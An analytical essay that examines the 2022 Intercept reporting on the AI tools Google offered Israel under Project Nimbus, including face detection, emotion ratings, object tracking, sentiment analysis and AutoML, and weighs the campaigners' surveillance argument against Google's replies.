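# The 2022 Reporting on Google's AI Tools for Israel under Project Nimbus, and the Surveillance Argument Built on It

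## The Nimbus contract and the training materials published in 2022

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, announced in April 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In July 2022, Sam Biddle's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel*, published in The Intercept, described the materials Google was using to train the contract's users. The materials covered, among many other things, software that detects faces in images and assigns emotions to them. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign of Google and Amazon workers and outside groups, cited the materials as evidence that Nimbus enables surveillance of Palestinians. Google responded that the campaign was misrepresenting the contract. Much of the disagreement is about how much one can infer about a government's use of tools from the fact that it can order them.

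### What Israel bought

A government that buys cloud services stores its files and runs its programs on the provider's machines instead of its own, and officials reach them over a network. The provider's share of the work depends on the type of service, and Google explained the division to Nimbus users in a webinar on 14 October 2021. In its slides, Google (2021) listed the layers of a computer system, from hardware, storage and networks at the bottom to content, access policies and usage at the top. An organisation with its own server room manages every layer. One that rents "infrastructure as a service" gets servers, storage and networking, and runs its own software on them. With "platform as a service", Google also manages the environment in which the customer's programs run, and with fully managed services it handles more of the layers. The customer remains responsible for securing its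 own data.

Google's ready-made AI tools are at the managed end of this range. A ministry can send one of them a photograph or a recording and get an analysis back without its own machine-learning staff or training data. The tools are part of a catalogue that also includes databases, virtual machines and backup storage. A customer switches on the services it wants inside a "project", the unit Google uses to track usage and handle billing.

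Public clouds appeal to governments for fairly mundane reasons. In *שימוש משרדי ממשלה בענן ציבורי וההיערכות להקמת ענן מרכזי*, an audit of ministries' use of public clouds, the State Comptroller of Israel (2021) expected better service to citizens, smaller differences between ministries and more efficient operations. The Comptroller also warned of risks to information security and privacy.

Nimbus began in early 2019. The Finance Ministry leads it, and the Israeli government's procurement site lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the participants. In April 2021 the Finance Ministry announced that Amazon and Google had won the tender over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. NDTV described a project for the public sector and the military in four phases: building the infrastructure, writing a policy for moving government onto it, carrying out the move, and controlling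 and optimising what runs there. *Migrating the state into corporate clouds*, a peer-reviewed article on the project, describes the aim as moving "the entire Israeli state" into data centres that companies own.

The Times of Israel's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services* put the Nimbus tender at four billion shekels, or $1.2 billion, while NDTV gave the same shekel figure as the initial investment in local cloud sites. Either way, the sum measures the scale of the whole project and doesn't show how much AI Israel has bought from Google. In return, Google and AWS promised purchases and industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20% of the contract, according to Calcalist's *AWS and Google set to generate 3,000 new jobs*.

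The Times of Israel's *Anonymous Google, Amazon workers decry deal with Israel* reported that, according to officials, the contract would initially run for seven years and could be extended to 23 in total. The plan was for six data centres in Israel. Until they opened, the companies would serve Israeli customers from Ireland, the Netherlands and Frankfurt. The contract also bars both companies from denying service to particular government bodies. According to Israeli documents reviewed by The Intercept (2024), the services are subject to terms that Israel had adjusted for Nimbus.

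In April 2021, the Finance Ministry announced that Nimbus would provide an all-encompassing cloud solution for "the government, the defense establishment and others". This made it public that Nimbus had military customers fifteen months before Biddle's report on the training materials. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) names both the Ministry of Defense and the IDF as customers. The "others" include academics. IUCC, which buys computing services for Israeli universities, has signed Nimbus agreements for both Google's and Amazon's clouds.

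### The workers' letter of October 2021

On 12 October 2021, Google and Amazon employees published a letter in The Guardian calling on their companies to pull out of Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. The Times of Israel reported more than 90 signatories at Google and over 300 at Amazon. They signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, so outsiders could not check the numbers.

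A day later, more than 40 organisations launched No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that supported the letter and shared its aim of ending the contract. They included Jewish Voice for Peace, MPower Change and the digital-rights group Fight for the Future. Fight for the Future's launch announcement, *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers*, gave a higher count of signatories than the newspaper had.

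The signatories already claimed that Nimbus would allow more surveillance of Palestinians. But the public knew almost nothing about which services the contract covered, and according to Biddle, neither did most Google employees. Ariel Koren, a Google employee who opposed the project, told The Intercept the following summer that the company had given staff no details about its scope. Google was already teaching Israeli officials about these services two days after the letter came out, in the infrastructure webinar for Nimbus users.

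### How the materials came to light

Jack Poulson had resigned in protest from a research job at Google in 2018 and by 2022 directed Tech Inquiry, a watchdog group. He found a web address in Israeli contracting documents for an online training portal that Google had set up for Nimbus users, and he passed it to The Intercept. The portal was publicly accessible, and Biddle's report of 24 July 2022 drew on its slides, documents and videos, including recordings of webinars in which Google engineers took audience questions.

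The materials came from Google's own portal, which appears in the slides as the "New Google Training Portal for Nimbus", so they are better evidence than an anonymous leak would be. But a company is unlikely to leave sensitive details of a military customer's plans on a page that anyone can open. A portal of this kind would be expected to contain course materials, and for the most part it did.

Two of the slide decks are on DocumentCloud, a site where newsrooms post source documents. The Intercept apparently put them there to accompany its report. One is from the webinar of 14 October 2021, which two members of Google's public-sector team in Israel and an engineer from its navigation company Waze presented in a mix of Hebrew and English. Most of the deck covers basic infrastructure, including permissions, virtual machines, storage, software containers and monitoring. The last agenda item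 is a tour of AI tools for analysing images, video, speech and text.

Some of the webinar's slides describe the dedicated teams Google had set up for Nimbus, including account managers, cloud architects, and security and training staff. Google also outlined a training programme of classroom teaching, on-demand courses, practical labs and certification, and told officials to register for the labs with their government email addresses. One of the labs it recommended covered data, machine learning and AI. The slides include no Israeli application of the AI tools. Their customer examples are the US Navy, which uses Google's software to spot rust on ships in drone photographs, and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where doctors used it to build models that detect disease in medical images.

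The other deck, Google's *Cloud OnBoard Big Data and Machine Learning*, is even more generic. Its exercises involve New York taxi fares, cat breeds, airline complaints and chest X-rays, and Nimbus appears only on the closing slides, which direct participants to the portal and to further webinars in a "Nimbus Bootcamp". But Biddle's report took its most striking details from this deck. They were the line "Faces, facial landmarks, emotions" in a list of image-analysis features, and a demonstration on the giant grinning face at the entrance to Luna Park, an amusement park in Sydney.

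The deck also contains the phrase "Magical AI goodness". Jathan Sadowski, a scholar of automation at Monash University, told The Intercept that the webinar PDF "constantly" used the phrase, which he saw as empty salesmanship. It appears once in the deck's text, on a slide that pairs it with "Lots of pain", right after a slide that reads "ML is hard!". The joke is about how difficult machine learning is for most people. Google was certainly selling, since the next part of the course offers its products as the remedy, but Sadowski's reading is harsher than the slide supports.

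Some documents carried a symbol combining Google's logo with the Israeli flag, but Biddle acknowledged that for the most part they appeared to be standard teaching materials that Google had presented to cloud customers elsewhere. The decks support this. Several slides in the October 2021 webinar have copyright notices from 2019, before Israel had chosen Google, and the machine-learning course opens with a forecast of how many smart devices there would be "by 2020".

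### Available, capable, used

A reader could take three claims from Biddle's report. The first, availability, is that Israeli government users could order a given tool under Nimbus. The second, capability, is that the tool could do work that surveillance requires, such as picking people out of camera footage. The third, use, is that an Israeli agency actually used the tool to watch people. Each claim needs its own evidence, but they are easy to confuse because each makes the next more plausible.

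The training materials are good evidence that the tools were available to Israel, since Google would have had little reason to teach officials about tools they could not order. According to the webinar slides, the Israeli region, the local group of data centres, would also offer a very wide range of services, like Google's regions elsewhere, and would receive new ones as Google released them. Biddle concluded that Google was providing Israel with its full suite of cloud AI tools. That is probably right, though it goes a little beyond what course slides can establish. A course that Google gives everywhere will describe the whole catalogue, whether or not every item is open to every customer, and only the contract's list of services could confirm each tool. It is also safer to say that the tools were "on offer" than that Google was "providing" them, since a customer has to switch a service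 on before it does anything.

The Intercept reported that the materials also mentioned training for individual agencies through Coursera, an online learning service, and gave the Ministry of Defense as an example. The reference does not appear in the two decks on DocumentCloud, so the report relies on Biddle's reading of the rest of the portal. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since the Finance Ministry had named the defence establishment as a beneficiary from the outset. The reference shows that Google was prepared to have Defense Ministry staff learn its cloud, but does not show which courses they took, if any, or what work they had in mind.

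It is harder to judge from the slides how capable the tools are. The slides list functions and demonstrate them on harmless pictures, and the list suggests that some would help someone sort through surveillance footage. How much they would help depends on the limits Google has built into each tool and on the customer's existing data and cameras. The slides cover little about the limits and nothing about the data or cameras. Biddle filled this gap with interviews and a precedent from outside the portal. In 2020, US Customs and Border Protection had turned to Google Cloud to process images from its surveillance towers on the border. This is useful evidence of what such tools can do, but it involves a different customer in a different country, so it has no bearing on whether Israel did the same.

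The training materials gave no specifics about how Israel would use Nimbus, as Biddle wrote. That omission should not count in Google's favour either, because Google's standard course would have looked the same whether the army planned to run face detection on checkpoint footage or the tax authority wanted to scan forms. Usage and billing records, audit logs, internal military documents, or testimony from people who operated the systems could show how Israel used Nimbus. Some of these records must exist, since Google bills its customers by what they use, but the company did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

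In the project's first years, the tools in Google's slides were available to most of the government well before ministries had moved their work to the new cloud. Microsoft had lost the tender, but it had long been entrenched in Israel, with a network of partner companies that employed tens of thousands of people, according to Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* (2021). Globes' *Israeli ministries slow to adopt AWS, Google cloud services* reported that most ministries were still working with Microsoft thirty months after the award. The army and the Ministry of Defense may have moved faster or slower than the rest, and a figure for ministries in general doesn't show which.

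## What the tools in the training materials do

Most of the concern about the training materials involves four products. Cloud Vision analyses still images, a video service follows objects through footage, and a language service rates the sentiment of text. Google has pre-trained the models for these three, so a customer can use them at once, but Google decides what they return. The fourth, AutoML, trains a custom model on the customer's own data, so the customer decides what it returns.

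### Cloud Vision

A customer's program sends Cloud Vision an image and a list of analyses to run, and gets structured text back. When Google Cloud (2015) introduced the service, customers could already combine several analyses on one image. Label detection identifies the main things in a picture, such as a car or a cat, from a broad set of categories. Google suggested using the labels to make image collections searchable, and an agency could use them the same way to find pictures of trucks among a million camera stills. The feature that reads text in images got little attention in 2022, although a legible number plate or identity card may identify someone more reliably than a photograph of their face.

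Face detection draws a box around each face in an image. According to Google Cloud's *Detect faces*, it also locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rates how likely the face is to show joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Each rating is on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or is given as "unknown". In the sample response in Google Cloud's *Detecting faces*, the confidence is 0.93 for the face and 0.58 for the landmarks. Joy is rated "very likely" and the other three emotions "very unlikely". The response also gives the angle of the head and rates how likely the picture is to be blurred or underexposed. Surveillance cameras often produce blurred or underexposed pictures, and the software is likely to do worse on them.

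### Detecting a face and recognising a person

The face detection response has no field for a name. If a camera at a checkpoint photographed three people in a queue, the tool would return three boxes with landmarks and ratings. An official would learn that there were three faces, where they were in the frame, which way they were turned and perhaps that one person was wearing a hat.

Face recognition also needs a gallery of known faces. The software reduces each face in the photograph to a set of measurements, compares them with those of the faces in the gallery, and returns the closest match, or none if nothing is close enough. The official might now get three names from the same photograph, some of them possibly wrong. If one of the three people comes back the next day, face recognition can connect the two visits, whereas face detection produces a new box with no link to the old one.

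*How can I implement a facial image classification feature like Google Photo?*, a post on Google's community forum, is from a customer who had used Google's software to cut the faces out of photographs but could not find a service to group the faces by person. The only reply was that Google did not support recognition of specific individuals.

Google once made a narrow exception and offered face recognition for celebrities. Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition* describes a feature that compared faces with Google's own gallery of thousands of celebrities and named any match. Google intended it for media companies and approved partners working with professionally shot footage. The feature was consistent with Google's decision not to sell general-purpose face recognition, which 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial ‘Celebrity Recognition’ API that follows AI Principles* contrasted with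 the services of Microsoft and Amazon. The feature also shows that Google could build face recognition and that the limit in Cloud Vision was a product decision.

*Is Google Actually Selling Facial Recognition to Israel?*, an article in the trade publication ID Tech Wire, traced the reporting about faces to page 100 of a 179-page slide deck on Google Cloud's general capabilities. That page lists face detection among the features of Cloud Vision. ID Tech also doubted that the army would want the tool, because the army already had Blue Wolf, a system that lets soldiers match Palestinians' faces against a database using a smartphone camera. The Israeli government had previously gone to specialist companies for face recognition. ID Tech accepted that none of this ruled out military use of Google's technology.

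ID Tech was right about the slide, but The Intercept had not claimed that Google was selling face recognition. Biddle wrote of "facial detection" and explained that Google had limited Cloud Vision to it. The confusion came more from other people's descriptions of the tools. One Google worker told Biddle that an AI could comb through surveillance feeds "to find specific people", which Cloud Vision's face detection can't do by itself. It could supply cropped faces to a separate recognition system, but an army with such a system presumably already has a way to detect faces.

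ID Tech's argument about Blue Wolf also applies only to faces. An army that can already identify people might still want help sorting video or searching images for vehicles. ID Tech left out the same Google worker's concern about AutoML, which is harder to dismiss.

### The Luna Park slide and the reading of emotions

The Intercept reported that in Google's Luna Park demonstration, Cloud Vision rated the giant grinning sculpture "very unlikely" to show any of the listed emotions. Its labels for the scene included "place of worship" at 83%, "Hindu temple" at 74% and "amusement park" at 64%.

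The percentages add up to far more than 100 because the software scores each label separately. The top two labels are consistent, since a Hindu temple is a place of worship, but both are wrong, and the correct label scored lowest of the three. The practical effect depends on the customer's cut-off. A customer who kept only labels above 70% would have classified the amusement park as a temple and discarded the correct label.

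The emotion ratings also went wrong. The software rates emotions only after it finds a face, so it had evidently mistaken the sculpture for one, which would be an error if the goal were to count people. It then rated joy "very unlikely" despite the sculpture's huge grin. That rating was arguably correct, since a sculpture feels nothing, but the software had no way to determine that.

One picture is not enough to establish an error rate, and a painted sculpture several metres high is a hard test for software meant for human faces. The software might do much better on ordinary photographs. Still, Google chose this picture for a sales demonstration and left the wrong answers on the slide.

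Even a tool that detected every smile could not reliably identify happiness, because people also smile from politeness or nerves. They may also hide their anger in front of a soldier. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had warned for years that software claiming to identify age, gender and emotional state could be biased, unreliable or invasive.

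Microsoft accepted part of this criticism a month before Biddle's report came out. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, it acknowledged that there was no consensus on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expression and feeling does not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also warned that such tools could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Microsoft closed emotion detection to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing ones until 30 June 2023 to stop using it, though it saw value in some controlled uses for accessibility.

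The Emotional AI Lab, a research group led by Andrew McStay of Bangor University, pointed out that Microsoft was withdrawing only open-ended access, in which any customer can use the tool for any purpose. The lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* called the decision "not a slam-dunk". But Google was offering open-ended access through Cloud Vision, so Microsoft's reasons apply directly to that product.

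The ratings would probably be of little help at a checkpoint, and the danger is that an official might act on them anyway. The four emotions don't include fear or nervousness, which a guard might care about most, and a rating of "anger" would not distinguish a dangerous person from someone angry about a three-hour wait.

### Following objects through video

Object tracking takes a video and returns a list of the objects in it. According to Google Cloud's *Track objects*, each object comes with a label, such as "car" or "bike", and a box giving its position at every time step. If a red car and a blue car both appear for five seconds, the software returns a separate track for each. Label detection on the same video would return only the word "car", without positions.

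This is probably the most useful of the pre-trained tools for surveillance, since people watching cameras spend much of their time waiting for something to happen. With tracks, an analyst could jump to the two minutes when a truck stopped beside a fence, or count the vehicles on a road each night. Google's video service has also had related features for people since May 2020. According to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence release notes*, they locate faces and people in footage and identify attributes such as glasses.

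A track links the red car in one frame to the red car in the next. It does not identify anyone, and the response contains nothing that would link the track to the same car in another video. The label's identifying code refers to an entry in Google's database of general knowledge, such as the entry for cars, not to that particular vehicle. To follow someone across a city, an agency would need to connect the tracks from different cameras, using number plates, face recognition or a person's judgement.

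### Sentiment in text

For text, sentiment analysis returns a score and a magnitude. The score runs from -1.0 (negative) to 1.0 (positive). The magnitude starts at zero, has no upper limit and measures the total amount of emotion, positive and negative, so longer texts tend to have higher magnitudes. In an example from Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics*, the Gettysburg Address has a score of 0.2 and a magnitude of 3.6, which Google interprets as slightly positive and relatively emotional. A score near zero can mean that a text expresses little emotion or that its strong positive and negative emotions cancel out, and the magnitude helps to distinguish these cases.

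The tool does not distinguish one negative emotion from another. According to Google's documentation, it identifies both "angry" and "sad" text as negative. A post mourning a dead relative could therefore get the same score as one threatening a soldier, which makes the tool a poor way to find threats.

A variant of the tool rates the sentiment towards each person or thing in a text, and one of Google's examples shows how this can mislead. A fan writes that Marvin Gaye is the best and that it was sad when he died. The tool gives the first mention of Gaye 0.4 and the second -0.2, because it counts the fan's grief as negative sentiment towards him. The overall score is 0.1.

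The tools' abilities also vary by language. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Language Support* listed Arabic for ordinary sentiment analysis but not Hebrew. Only English, Japanese and Spanish had the version that rates sentiment towards particular people or things. An agency could therefore score an Arabic post as negative but would need another tool, or a translation, to find out what the writer was negative about. The absence of Hebrew doesn't suggest a purpose, since Google sells the same service worldwide and the list also includes Thai and Vietnamese.

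Biddle's report also mentioned sentiment analysis of speech. One way to do this is to transcribe a recording and analyse the text, but this loses the tone of voice and can introduce transcription errors.

### AutoML and edge deployment

Google determines what the pre-trained tools can return. Face detection, for example, cannot give a customer a name because its response has no field for one. AutoML removes this restriction because the customer writes the labels.

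An agency that wants to spot a certain kind of pickup truck could have its staff collect photographs, label each one "pickup" or "other", and upload them to Google's cloud. AutoML would then adjust a model until its output matched the labels as closely as possible, and the staff could test it on photographs they had kept out of the training. None of this takes much expertise. O'Reilly (2019) advertised a conference talk by Kaz Sato in which the whole procedure was to upload the labelled data, press a train button and wait 24 hours.

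If the staff label photographs of faces with names instead, the same steps produce a model that sorts new photographs by person. Cloud Vision's limit does not apply, because the custom model is separate and returns whatever labels the agency gave its examples. Google could still forbid this use in its terms or look for it in other ways, but the tool's design does not prevent it.

AutoML's image tools are poorly suited to identifying people across a whole population. A model trained with them chooses from a fixed list of labels and needs example photographs for each one. It might work tolerably for a watchlist of fifty people with many pictures of each. But adding a fifty-first would mean training it again, and the model would compare every passer-by with the same fifty people, so some strangers would look like matches. Recognition systems for large populations avoid much of this by searching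 a gallery of faces, where adding a person can take a single photograph and no new training.

The Intercept wrote that AutoML would let Israel train models "for virtually any purpose it wishes". That is too broad for AutoML alone but closer to the truth for Google's cloud as a whole, where customers can also run their own training code, or rent servers and install software they have built or bought elsewhere. An agency that wanted to recognise faces across a population would more likely use these options, which depend more on ordinary storage and computing power than on the AI tools that drew attention in 2022.

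Josh Marxen, a Google Cloud engineer who protested against the contract, told Forbes that the products "work together as a suite". Biometric Update's *$1.2B Israel defense cloud contract includes face detection; Google, Amazon workers protest* repeated the remark. Damini Satija, who leads Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, told The Intercept that the option of training on surveillance data Israel already held made the risks worse. Labelled examples are often the hardest thing to get when training a model, and a state with a database of named faces already has them.

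Google Cloud's *Export AutoML Edge models* describes how customers can also download some custom image models, in formats for phones, web browsers, small devices and their own servers. These "edge" models cannot make predictions on Google's platform, so customers have to install them elsewhere. Google can record that a customer trained and exported a model, but the pictures the customer later analyses with it need never pass through Google's systems.

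Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the AI auditing company Parity, told The Intercept that countries could use AutoML to build "shoddy surveillance systems that only seem like they work". She also warned that a body camera, traffic camera or phone running a model locally could become a surveillance device without Google knowing. If both happened together, Google would have no chance to notice the bad model's mistakes.

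### The question about lying

In one of the Nimbus webinars, an audience member asked whether data could be processed through Nimbus to determine if someone was lying. The engineer leading the session replied, apparently as a joke, "I'm a bit scared to answer that question", and then said that in principle the answer was yes. A second Google representative explained that with the right data, a customer could train a model to estimate from the sound of a person's voice how likely it was that they were lying. The representative added that this would take a tremendous amount of data, and that access to Google's computing power was one of the advantages of Nimbus.

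The answer is true in a trivial sense, because a customer can train a model on any recordings labeled "lie" and "truth". But the model might not detect lying. Somebody has to supply the labels, and outside a staged experiment it is often impossible to know who was lying. If the recordings labeled as lies came mostly from frightened people under interrogation, the model might detect fear, or even the acoustics of the interrogation room, and more computing power would not fix these problems.

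According to The Intercept, a broad body of research has found lie detection to be junk science, whether by polygraph or by AI analysis of voices and faces. A Google worker who had reviewed the materials said the answer should have been no, "because that does not exist". McStay called the exchange "disturbing" and warned that technology built on such a divided field would "automate unreliability".

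Google had been more careful with another customer, who wanted to judge how stressed callers to a support centre were from their breathing and tone of voice. Kahn (2022) quoted Andrew Moore of Google Cloud as the source for the company having avoided the project because of the risk of racial or ethnic bias. That risk would be at least as serious in software meant to detect lies. But Google could decline the support-centre project because it knew about it, and a customer training a model on rented machines may not have to ask.

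The Intercept did not identify the questioner or the person's agency, if any. The exchange is good evidence that Google's staff were willing to oversell the technology, but one audience question is not evidence that anyone in the Israeli government planned to build a lie detector.

### What Google still offers in 2026

Google has since withdrawn some of these tools. In September 2026, it ended support for the video service behind object tracking, according to Google Cloud's *弃用 Video Intelligence API*, a Chinese version of its retirement notice. Google Cloud's *Vision API 淘汰項目*, a July 2026 list of features withdrawn from Cloud Vision, includes celebrity recognition but not face detection or labels. Google Cloud has also closed AutoML for text and video, but the version for images remains.

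| Tool | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labels and face detection, including emotion ratings | Offered |
| Celebrity recognition | Ended 16 September 2025 |
| Object tracking in video | Unsupported since 14 September 2026; closes 14 September 2027 |
| Sentiment analysis of text | Offered |
| AutoML for images, with edge export | Offered |
| AutoML for video | Ended 31 July 2025 |
| AutoML for text | Ended 15 June 2025 |

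These dates are for Google's general catalogue, and Israel's arrangements under Nimbus may differ. The closures may not leave customers with fewer capabilities. Google directs users of the video service, and customers who trained their own text and video models, to Gemini, its family of general-purpose models. Gemini models take instructions in ordinary language, so a customer can ask about a video without choosing from a fixed menu of features. The 2022 slides therefore probably understate what a Google Cloud customer can do with footage today.

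## How the campaign argued that Nimbus enables surveillance, and what Google replied

Nine months before The Intercept published the training materials, campaigners were arguing that Nimbus enables surveillance. In their October 2021 letter, Google and Amazon workers grouped Nimbus with the companies' contracts with the US Department of Defense, immigration authorities and police, and criticised this pattern for its "lack of transparency", as Common Dreams (2021) reported. They wrote that Nimbus "allows for further surveillance of and unlawful data collection on Palestinians". A day later, the organisers of No Tech for Apartheid predicted that Google and Amazon would "make it easier" for Israel to surveil Palestinians.

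Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, went further, saying in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that the companies' services already power drones, surveillance and weaponry for the Israeli military. Greer gave no evidence that the services were being used this way.

Workers explained their reasoning more fully on 26 July 2022, two days after Biddle's report, in the Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community*. They feared that the cloud would store CCTV footage, checkpoint photographs and biometric data, and that it would host an identification system that decides where Palestinians may go. They also objected to serving the Israel Land Authority, a civilian body that they accused of segregating Palestinians. They did not mention Biddle's report or any of Google's AI tools. Google's limits on Cloud Vision do not weaken the argument about storage,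 because a separate recognition system can use photographs on a rented server as well as it can use those on the army's own machines.

### What the report added

After Biddle's report, opponents of Nimbus could point to specific products, such as face detection, object tracking and sentiment analysis, where before they could only speak of "technology" or "cloud services". In *Google, Amazon face new protests over contract with Israeli government and military*, Field credited the training materials with helping to spur the protests of 8 September 2022, when hundreds of people rallied in New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Durham, North Carolina.

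Ariel Koren's resignation from Google on 30 August contributed to the protests, as well as the report. She accused the company of ordering her to move to São Paulo as punishment for opposing Nimbus. Google said that it had investigated and found no retaliation, and that the National Labor Relations Board had dismissed her complaint. The Alphabet Workers Union endorsed the campaign after she left. The organisers' call to the protests, the Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus are Sharing Stories and Organizing Action this Thursday* (2022), led with her resignation and the stories of 15 other workers.

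### How the report changed in retelling

Some outlets described the materials accurately. Bloomberg's *Google Workers Protest $1.2 Billion Israeli Contract* (2022) mentioned tools that detect faces and track objects, and the presenter of Democracy Now!'s *No Tech for Apartheid* (2022) read out Biddle's sentence about them.

The materials were mostly standard course materials from an open portal, but other accounts got their origin wrong. Waging Nonviolence's *Tech workers demand Google and Amazon end contract that fuels Israeli apartheid* attributed the list of tools to "Google's own internal documents", and GeekWire attributed it to a "leaked" slide deck. The difference matters because a confidential document written for Israel might have shown what Google knew about its customer's plans.

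Some accounts also described face detection as face recognition. GeekWire wrote of technologies "capable of recognizing faces", which may just be loose wording, since people also talk of software "recognising" that something is a face. In a post written after August 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explicitly listed "face recognition and detection" among the services in Google's 2022 documents, although Biddle had explained that Google limited Cloud Vision to detection. The mistake hurts the campaign's case, because Google can truthfully deny selling general-purpose face recognition and so seem to answer the whole argument.

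The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on companies' conduct, listed Biddle's article under the headline *Google allegedly offers to augment Israel’s ability to surveil people*, although Biddle had written that the tools *could* augment that ability. The Intercept's own later summary was also slightly stronger than the original. Biddle's 2022 report mentioned the Ministry of Defense as an example of an agency that could get its own training. The Intercept (2025) wrote that the report had shown that the full suite of AI tools was available to state customers "including the Ministry of Defense", which is probably true but merges two separate findings.

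### Two meanings of "enables"

The claim that Nimbus "enables" surveillance can mean that it makes surveillance possible or easier, or that Israel is using it for surveillance. Nimbus could make surveillance easier even if Israel were not using it for that purpose.

Campaigners have used "enable" and similar words both for what Nimbus could make possible and for what they say it already does. No Tech for Apartheid's petition page said that the companies' cloud services "may be used" to support the Land Authority's data collection, but also that Google and Amazon were already helping to make Israeli apartheid more efficient and deadlier. In its April 2024 *No Tech For Genocide Day of Action*, the campaign accused Google of "enabling and profiting from" genocide through Nimbus. It also cited the army's use of Google Photos for face recognition in Gaza, but Google Photos is a consumer product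 separate from Nimbus.

The argument that campaigners and The Intercept's interviewees made in 2022 supports the weaker meaning. Nobody set it out formally, but it has four premises:

1. Israeli forces already conduct mass surveillance of Palestinians.
2. Those forces can use Nimbus.
3. The tools in Nimbus would help them.
4. Google could not detect or stop such use.

If all four are true, Nimbus makes more surveillance possible, and nobody at Google can prevent it. They would not show that Israel had used Nimbus for surveillance.

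### Israel's existing surveillance of Palestinians

When the workers wrote their letter, little was public about how the army used face recognition in the West Bank. A month later, The Washington Post (2021) used accounts from six former soldiers to describe Blue Wolf, the army's face-matching phone app. After a soldier photographs someone, the screen flashes yellow if the soldier should detain the person, red for an arrest, or green to let them pass. The app's database is a reduced version of one called Wolf Pack. According to one former soldier, Wolf Pack has profiles of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family histories, education and a security rating. In 2020, army units competed to take the most photographs, for prizes such as a night off.

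Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) described another system, Red Wolf, used at checkpoints in Hebron. Cameras photograph people as they enter, and software compares their faces with the army's records and shows the soldier on duty whether they may pass. If the software finds no match, it enrols the person without their consent. A commander who had served in Hebron said that soldiers match faces to identity cards until the system can recognise them. Palestinians are the only residents of the area who have to use these checkpoints.

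Much of this evidence is anonymous testimony collected through Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans that opposes the occupation. But the testimony is well corroborated. The Post obtained a screenshot of Blue Wolf, and the army had mentioned the technology in a recruitment brochure. Two Hebron residents told Amnesty that soldiers at the checkpoint had identified them without seeing their papers. Amnesty chose not to speak to Israeli officials during its research, and Israel had not answered its request for a response by publication.

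The army has mostly defended the surveillance without discussing its details. It told the Post that "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism. After Amnesty's report, it referred to "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. These replies address whether the surveillance is justified, while the premise is only that it exists.

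A more direct objection comes from an audit by the law firm Covington & Burling. According to The Jerusalem Post, the audit confirmed that checkpoints used face recognition but rejected claims that this was part of a mass surveillance programme. It examined technology from AnyVision, an Israeli company whose software checked the permits of Palestinians crossing into Israel. It therefore provides little evidence about soldiers photographing passers-by in Hebron, and the premise looks sound.

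These systems are weaker evidence against Google than they might appear. The Post did not link Blue Wolf or Wolf Pack to Google, and Amnesty could not say with certainty which companies supplied the face recognition tools. The systems show that Israel has the data and the will to conduct mass surveillance, and that it had built much of the infrastructure for it before Nimbus was running.

### Whether Israeli forces can use Nimbus

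The Finance Ministry had named the defence establishment as a beneficiary in April 2021, so campaigners had official support for this premise. Google's spokespeople came closer to disputing it than any other. Shannon Newberry told Bloomberg that government agencies would use Google's cloud for everyday workloads, or computing tasks, in areas like finance, health care, transportation and education, and that the project was "not directed to highly sensitive or classified workloads". Later that month, Atle Erlingsson of Google Cloud gave Field the same four examples and accused the protesters of "misrepresenting the contract". Erlingsson said Google's work was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence.

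Erlingsson also acknowledged to Wired that the Israeli military would have access to Nimbus. Google therefore accepted the premise of military access but denied that the work was aimed at a particular kind of military use.

"Directed at" describes a purpose, so Erlingsson's statement, if true, means that Google did not design its Nimbus services for secret weapons or intelligence work. The army could still use them for unclassified work, and a customer could use a general service for something Google did not have in mind. The statement introduces the four civilian ministries with "such as", so they are examples of users, not a complete list.

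Surveillance can also depend on work that would not usually be called highly sensitive or military. The Civil Administration, part of the Ministry of Defense, processes Palestinians' work and travel permits. A Breaking the Silence staff member told Amnesty International that the information it collects goes into Wolf Pack. An official could reasonably classify permit processing as everyday administration, even though soldiers at a checkpoint rely on the result. In East Jerusalem, the Israeli police run Mabat 2000, a camera network with face recognition. Police work is not military, so Erlingsson's statement does not cover it. Neither example is evidence that these systems run on Google's cloud, but Google could host both without contradicting its spokesperson.

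Newberry's version had been stronger because it covered all highly sensitive or classified workloads, while Erlingsson's covered only military workloads and tied them to weapons or intelligence. Google was still using the narrower wording in December 2023, according to KQED's *Protesting 'Project Nimbus'*. The change could have been deliberate, or Google could have kept using one spokesperson's phrasing.

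Google had reason to complain about how some people described the contract. The Tech Workers Coalition introduced Nimbus as "a major military contract", and EFF later called it a contract with the Israeli military. The Finance Ministry led the tender, and the project covers the whole government, most of whose computing is presumably routine. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, understated the military's role. When asked about Nimbus in November 2023, he described it as a request for proposals from the Finance Ministry. KQED pointed out that Israel's description of the project lists the Ministry of Defense and the army among the partners.

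### Whether the tools would help

One Google worker told The Intercept that Cloud Vision was a "primary concern" because it was so useful for surveillance, and that object recognition was also useful for choosing targets. The workers Biddle interviewed were commenting on Google's products and did not claim to know the Israeli army's systems. Aniran Chandravongsri, a Google Cloud engineer who helped organise the Seattle protest, told GeekWire that he did not think he had worked on military services for Nimbus. But he said much of what he built had so many uses that he could not be sure where it ended up.

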